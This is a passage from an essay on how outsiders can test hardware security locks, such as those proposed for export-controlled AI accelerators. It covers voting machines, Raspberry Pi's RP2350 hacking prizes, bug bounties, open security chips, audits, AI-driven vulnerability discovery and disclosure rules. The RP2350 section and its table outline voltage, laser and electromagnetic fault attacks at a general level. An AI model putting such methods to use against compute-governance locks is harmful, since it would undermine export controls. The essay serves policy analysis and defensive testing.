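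Makers of American voting machines were much less welcoming than the NSA, so researchers bought the machines second-hand. In 2007 Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, paid $82 for five of a county's surplus machines. The same year, California required its main suppliers to provide source code and sample machines as a condition of keeping their machines in use, and gave both to university teams. The teams found serious flaws in all of the machines within a few weeks, and the state published most of the results.

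Copyright law remained a threat to researchers without a state's backing. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research on voting machines from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Two years later the DEF CON hacker conference opened a Voting Village with more than 25 pieces of election equipment, much of it from eBay and government auctions. A Danish researcher took control of one machine over Wi-Fi within about 90 minutes, using a Windows flaw from 2003. Virginia stopped using its paperless touchscreen machines that September, after its election officials considered the results.

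The Librarian broadened the exemption in 2018 to cover nearly any lawfully acquired device, so an American who owns an H100 can probably test its locks without breaking this law. But the exemption doesn't permit anyone to distribute a tool for removing them, which is what hobbyists usually want to do. The bigger difference is price, because an H100 costs far more than the surplus voting machines that a county sold at five for $82. California's approach would work better for accelerators, since a government can demand hardware and source code before it approves a product. The Commerce Department could require the same of a chip maker that wants easier export licences.

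Apple lends special iPhones to selected researchers for renewable one-year periods. Researchers can run their own code on these phones with privileges that ordinary owners don't have, so they can study the system without breaking in first. In 2023 Apple said that participants had found 130 serious flaws since the programme began. Participants have to report what they find, and they can't discuss it until a date Apple sets. When the programme launched, Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in other companies' products, said it would probably not take part because this rule conflicted with its policy of publishing after 90 days.

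An accelerator maker could lend development boards on similar terms. Borrowers would save the $18,000 that a used H100 card costs, but they would have to return the board, so they couldn't grind open the package. Development chips also often have different fuse settings from customers' chips. Someone studying a borrowed chip might learn a lot about its firmware and still miss a flaw in the lock that smugglers would try to break.

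### Raspberry Pi's prize

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap computers, invited the sort of physical attack that a governed accelerator would have to withstand. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot and circuits that detect sudden voltage changes. The company stored a secret in the chip's one-time-programmable memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to read it.

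According to Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?*, DEF CON put the chip in its conference badges, so 30,000 people received one on the day it launched. Nobody won the prize in the first month, and the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. One reader commented that he hadn't wanted to permanently alter his badge and couldn't buy a separate board in the United States until the previous week. Scarcity can therefore delay an attack even on a chip that costs about a dollar.

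Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) set generous terms for entrants. Nearly anyone could enter except the company's staff and their families, people under sanctions and residents of certain countries. Three judges, one of them independent, assessed the entries. Entrants kept ownership of their work, and the rules did not require them to keep it secret.

Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, presented the first public break on 27 December 2024, 141 days after the challenge opened. Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 hacking challenge has been beaten* reported that he had turned the chip's debugging functions back on. Three other entries succeeded, and a company that Raspberry Pi had paid to test the chip found a fifth attack.

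| Who found it | Method | What it achieved | Fixed in the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen, independent | Cut power to the one-time memory | Turned debugging on | Yes |
| Marius Muench, University of Birmingham | Dropped the chip's supply voltage | Ran unsigned code | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses, independent | Fired a laser at the back of the chip | Made the signature check examine the wrong data | Yes |
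| IOActive, a security company | Scanned the memory with a focused ion beam | Read stored bits in pairs | No |
| Hextree, paid by Raspberry Pi | Sent electromagnetic pulses into the chip | Left protected memory readable | Yes |

Cullen's attack took advantage of a safety feature. Before the chip reads its security settings from the one-time memory at startup, it reads a known value nearby to make sure the power is steady. Cullen cut the power just after this check, and the memory kept returning the known value in place of the settings. The chip interpreted that value as its settings, which happened to switch it to its alternative processor cores and allow debugging.

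Raspberry Pi announced in *Security through transparency* that it would pay each of the four winners the full $20,000, although the rules had promised only one prize. The company said it had overestimated how well its detectors worked and how much a laser attack would cost. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) then described all five attacks and suggested defences in an academic conference paper, *Security through Transparency*. The prize had produced much of what a console community produces, including notes that strangers could follow.

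Other people have tried to repeat the attacks on the RP2350 microcontroller, sometimes destroying a chip. Bits and Bytes Security (2026), a hobbyist's blog, describes one attempt. The hobbyist resoldered the chip with hot air and got it to print a greeting, but then it permanently stopped working. A single RP2350 costs $1.10, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, so a researcher could destroy more than 16,000 of them for the price of one used H100.

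The corrected version of the chip came out nearly a year after the original. Raspberry Pi changed only some of the wiring layers, which was enough to replace the boot ROM as well. It also withdrew unsold stock of the old version. Chips that customers had already bought kept their flaws.

The company offered another $20,000, this time for breaking the chip's firmware encryption by measuring how much power the chip uses. Nobody had won after almost six months, so it removed some of the defences and eventually moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). No winner is publicly known. The encryption may be very good, or, as one commenter suggested, the prize may be too small for the people who could break it. The first challenge is a reason for caution, because that chip also had no known successful attacks after one month.

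### DARPA's bounty

From July to October 2020, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a bug bounty called FETT on experimental processors designed to resist software attacks. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on them and found ten valid flaws.

Synack, which ran the bounty with DARPA, vetted the participants. They connected over the internet to programmable chips in Amazon's data centers that imitated the new designs, so they couldn't tamper with a physical processor's voltage or package. Raspberry Pi's prize was a much better test of how well a chip resists its owner. A remote bounty like DARPA's would test how well an accelerator resists a malicious customer, and it could handle hundreds of participants without anybody breaking a card.

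### A prize for accelerators

CNAS recommended in 2024 that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up bug bounties and red-teaming (authorised attacks) for on-chip mechanisms. It suggested starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of AI chips already on sale. It is unclear whether any agency has done so. The manufacturers' own bounties are the nearest public equivalent.

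Such a prize would have to include hardware, because two ruined H100 cards would cost a researcher more than Raspberry Pi's $20,000 prize. Giving five cards to each of ten teams would cost the sponsor $50 \times \$18{,}000 = \$900{,}000$, about a seventh of the top price of one Blackwell rack. A chip maker or the Commerce Department could easily afford that, although it would be a large research grant.

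The sponsor might spend much less by using rejected chips. A chip with faulty memory or too few working processor blocks is useless to a data center, but its boot ROM and security processor may still work. Nvidia could mount such chips on simple boards, and researchers could break them without destroying anything valuable. No official proposal to do this is known, and Nvidia might object because the boards would also give smugglers something cheap to practice on.

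The prize money could stay modest. It couldn't match the millions a Chinese company might gain from a private unlock, but Muench spent several months on the RP2350 and said he had "plenty of fun" doing it. People like him may care more about a difficult target and permission to publish than about a large payment. A prize that barred winners from publishing would put off many of them, and it wouldn't produce the public evidence that makes a prize useful to governments.

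### Publishing the design

Outsiders would need less time if they didn't have to reverse-engineer the security hardware first. In 2019, Google and the non-profit company lowRISC started OpenTitan, a security chip whose logic and firmware anyone can read. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open block that a manufacturer can put inside a larger processor to check its firmware and sign attestation reports. If Nvidia used Caliptra in an accelerator, outsiders could read the code that starts the chain of firmware checks. They would still have to trust that Nvidia had connected the block properly to the rest of the accelerator.

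Andrew Huang, who extracted the first Xbox's hidden code, describes plans for a partly open security chip on his blog, bunnie studios. He advised Cramium, a start-up that planned to publish the logic of the chip's encryption circuits and of one of its processor cores. Cramium's agreements with the factory kept the physical layout secret, and the circuits linking the chip's parts were also closed. An outsider could still simulate the published logic, give the simulation and the real chip the same random input, and look for differences. They could also run the chip at increasing speeds until it failed, then check whether it failed where the design predicted.

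Huang considered using older technology to make a chip whose entire layout could be public. He guessed that it might cost $200, compared with $5 for a mostly open one, and that almost no one would pay the difference. That is surely right for bank cards, but $200 is only about half a percent of the $40,555 that a new H100 costs as part of a server, so a fully open security chip might make more sense on an accelerator than in most other products.

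The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), which would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that could monitor all data going in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that the design would have to be fully open, because rival governments wouldn't otherwise trust it. China has little reason to trust Nvidia's assurance that an American device contains no hidden controls, and the United States would have as little reason to trust a Chinese one.

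Openness conflicts with physical security, though. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that building the mechanism deep into an accelerator may make it harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. A separate part is easier to inspect, but an owner may be able to disconnect it. Their compromise is to put the mechanism in dedicated blocks on the main chip and publish only the design of those blocks. They also warn that firmware on a proprietary chip would be harder to audit than a purpose-built processor.

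The tamper-proof enclosure would also add to the cost of testing, because opening it might permanently disable the accelerator. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes an extreme version, a small commercial detonator inside the heatsink. The team tried eight arrangements of explosives on Nvidia's P100, an accelerator from 2016. The testing was worthwhile, because in three of them the blast left the chip intact or had no clear effect. Repeating the tests on current accelerators would destroy a valuable chip in nearly every successful trial.

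### What a cheap board can and can't reproduce

A manufacturer could also put the accelerator's security block in a microcontroller that sells for a few dollars. Thousands of people could then attack the same boot code and signature checks that protect the far more expensive chip. Hobbyists who attacked the Nintendo Switch provided roughly this kind of scrutiny for other products that used the Tegra X1.

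In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab showed that studying a similar, more open device can reveal flaws in a locked one. Its researcher Thomas Roche wanted to attack the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, whose Infineon security chip runs only approved code. He bought a programmable smart card with a similar chip and the same encryption library, ran his own tests on it and found a timing flaw. He then used what he had learned to extract a secret key from a YubiKey. Yubico couldn't update the firmware on YubiKeys it had already sold.

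Some results wouldn't transfer from a cheap board to an accelerator. A fault attack depends on the exact moment, voltage and position on the chip, and the settings that work change when a manufacturer uses a different process or power supply. A researcher who glitched the cheap chip in an afternoon might therefore need weeks to find the right settings on the accelerator, and might destroy several cards in the process.

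The cheap board also can't show how the rest of the accelerator responds to its security block. A licence might work perfectly inside the block, which then sends a "stop" signal along a wire that the owner can cut. Cullen's attack on the RP2350 shows how much the design around the block matters. The memory repeated its last value, which was a flaw only in combination with the check value that Raspberry Pi had chosen. An accelerator with the same processor but different memory might not have that flaw, or might have another that nobody could find on the cheap board.

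Flaws in shared components transfer better. Raspberry Pi bought its one-time memory design from a supplier, and IOActive thinks its method of reading the bits would work on other memories of that type, but it hasn't tested this.

### Confidential audits

Manufacturers can hire outsiders to examine parts they won't show the public. The auditor may get source code, design documents and free chips, which is better access than hobbyists have. But the manufacturer usually decides which parts the auditor examines and for how long, and keeps the full report private.

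These audits find flaws. AMD gave Google's researchers the source code for the security processor in its server chips, and the resulting 2022 report listed 19 weaknesses that AMD had fixed. A nine-month review of Intel's equivalent technology confirmed ten more in 2023. Both companies let Google publish the findings, probably because it buys so many of their processors. Cloud companies that spend billions of dollars on Nvidia's accelerators could ask Nvidia for the same terms.

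A smaller customer usually sees only a certificate. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group, started a programme in which approved companies review firmware and publish a short summary. The summary identifies the exact firmware version and lists the remaining problems, while the manufacturer keeps the details. This suits an updatable product because a customer can check that it has the reviewed version.

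But the Infineon flaw that Roche found had been in the company's products for 14 years and had gone undetected through, by his count, about 80 high-level certification evaluations. The evaluators, with good equipment and privileged access, missed a mistake that one determined researcher found with about €11,000 of equipment. They may all have followed similar test plans, which smugglers and hobbyists don't have to do.

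An audit is also weak evidence for anyone who distrusts the parties involved. If Nvidia paid an American laboratory to examine a location check and published only "no serious flaws found", China would learn almost nothing. American officials could read the full report, but they would still have to judge whether a few weeks of testing could show that the check would withstand years of attacks by an owner with thousands of chips.

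### What AI models can find

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in code. In early 2026 Anthropic reported 22 flaws in the Firefox browser to its maker, Mozilla, which rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model had found them in two weeks. In April Anthropic reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the operating system that Ozment had studied. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own models, but Mozilla and OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaws.

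The models can also work without source code. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and that it had found firmware flaws that gave control of smartphones. Anyone can give a model the firmware files from Nvidia's driver package without owning an accelerator. Such analysis could replace much of the patient reading that console communities did, at least for firmware that isn't encrypted.

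An AI model can't review a boot ROM that nobody has extracted. Once somebody has a copy, the review might be quick, since a boot ROM can be as small as the Xbox One's. AI therefore makes people who can extract the code more important. A manufacturer already has the source code, so it could use the same models to find many of its own mistakes before production. A government that steals the source code could also use them to find those mistakes.

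Simulation can replace some of the physical work. A program can run a copy of the boot code, skip each instruction in turn and record which skips let unsigned code start. Muench's attack on the RP2350 relied on skipping one instruction, so such a simulation might have found it. Raspberry Pi added an emulator to its second challenge so that people without laboratory equipment could take part.

But a simulation contains only the behaviour its designers put into it. It wouldn't have revealed Cullen's flaw unless somebody already knew what the memory did when it lost power. An attacker also can't use it to find out how strong a voltage drop has to be, or whether the drop will trigger the chip's detectors. Gaasedelen had to learn this about the Xbox One by trial and error. An AI model can write the program that controls these trials and choose better settings to try next, but the trials still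 take time and wear out chips.

AI therefore helps outsiders most with the upper layers of an accelerator, which they already examine fairly well. It could also help them a great deal with the lower layers, but only after someone gives them the chips or code.

### Flaws that nobody can fix

Any of these substitutes could reveal a flaw in the boot ROM of a chip that thousands of foreign owners already have. Coordinated disclosure works poorly for such a flaw because nobody can repair those chips.

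Manufacturers tend to ask for a long delay or for silence. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke the MIFARE Classic, a chip in hundreds of millions of travel cards and building passes. Its maker, NXP, went to court to stop them from publishing. The judge refused, reasoning that any harm would come from the flawed chip, not the article about it. Five years later Volkswagen persuaded an English court to block a paper on an anti-theft chip for cars, although the researchers had warned the chip's maker months earlier. The researchers published the paper in 2015 with one sentence removed.

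Nvidia's position is harder to apply to a governed accelerator. In its statement against built-in controls, Nvidia argues that companies should eliminate vulnerabilities and never create them, and it recommends internal testing together with "independent validation". That works well when a flaw endangers the chip's owner, but fixing a flaw that lets the owner escape an export control protects the government's interests against those of Nvidia's own customer.

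Researchers generally want a deadline, because a company that can delay publication forever has little reason to fix a flaw quickly. Project Zero normally allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install a fix. In 2025 it also began announcing each flaw within a week of reporting it, naming the product but giving no technical details. A similar notice for accelerators would warn governments to stop relying on a lock without revealing how to remove it to smugglers. It would still help attackers somewhat, since people search harder when they know a flaw exists.

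A government can have conflicting interests in the same flaw. American agencies decide through an internal review whether to report the flaws they discover or keep them for spying. A flaw in an accelerator's security processor might let an American agency read data in a Chinese data center, but it might also let the owner of that data center remove an export lock. The Commerce Department would want Nvidia to know about the flaw immediately, while an intelligence agency might want to keep it secret.

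Chinese law, by contrast, restricts the sharing of security flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Researchers in China generally may not publish details before a fix is available, or pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. A repair shop in Shenzhen that found a flaw in an H100 could tell Nvidia, but it might break the law by telling the US Commerce Department or a researcher in Toronto.

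Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The law defines exploitation as something done without the system owner's permission. Owners who unlock their own accelerators have given permission, so the rule doesn't seem to cover the people an export-control lock is meant to stop.

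A workable rule for exported accelerators might require anyone who finds a flaw in a chip's lock to tell the manufacturer and the export authority at once, and require the authority to announce soon afterwards that the lock on that model was unreliable. The finder could publish the technical details once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw in its next chip, or earlier if someone else found it or smugglers were already using it. A fixed limit of perhaps two years on the wait would keep the manufacturer from stalling. No rule can stop a finder from selling the flaw privately, and a long wait makes that more tempting.

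It would be better to find such flaws before the chips leave the country. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, wrote in reply to a reader that the best balance between secrecy and openness may change as the number of vulnerable devices in use grows. His company held its contest at launch for that reason, hoping to fix the RP2350 before customers relied on it. CNAS similarly proposed allowing exports to riskier places only as the mechanisms are shown to work in safer ones. A chip maker could include the lock in accelerators sold at home for a year, let outsiders attack it and correct the silicon before any government depended on it abroad. Nvidia replaced the A100 after about two years, so a year of testing would use up about half of a chip's time as the newest model, and both the company and its foreign customers would probably oppose the delay.
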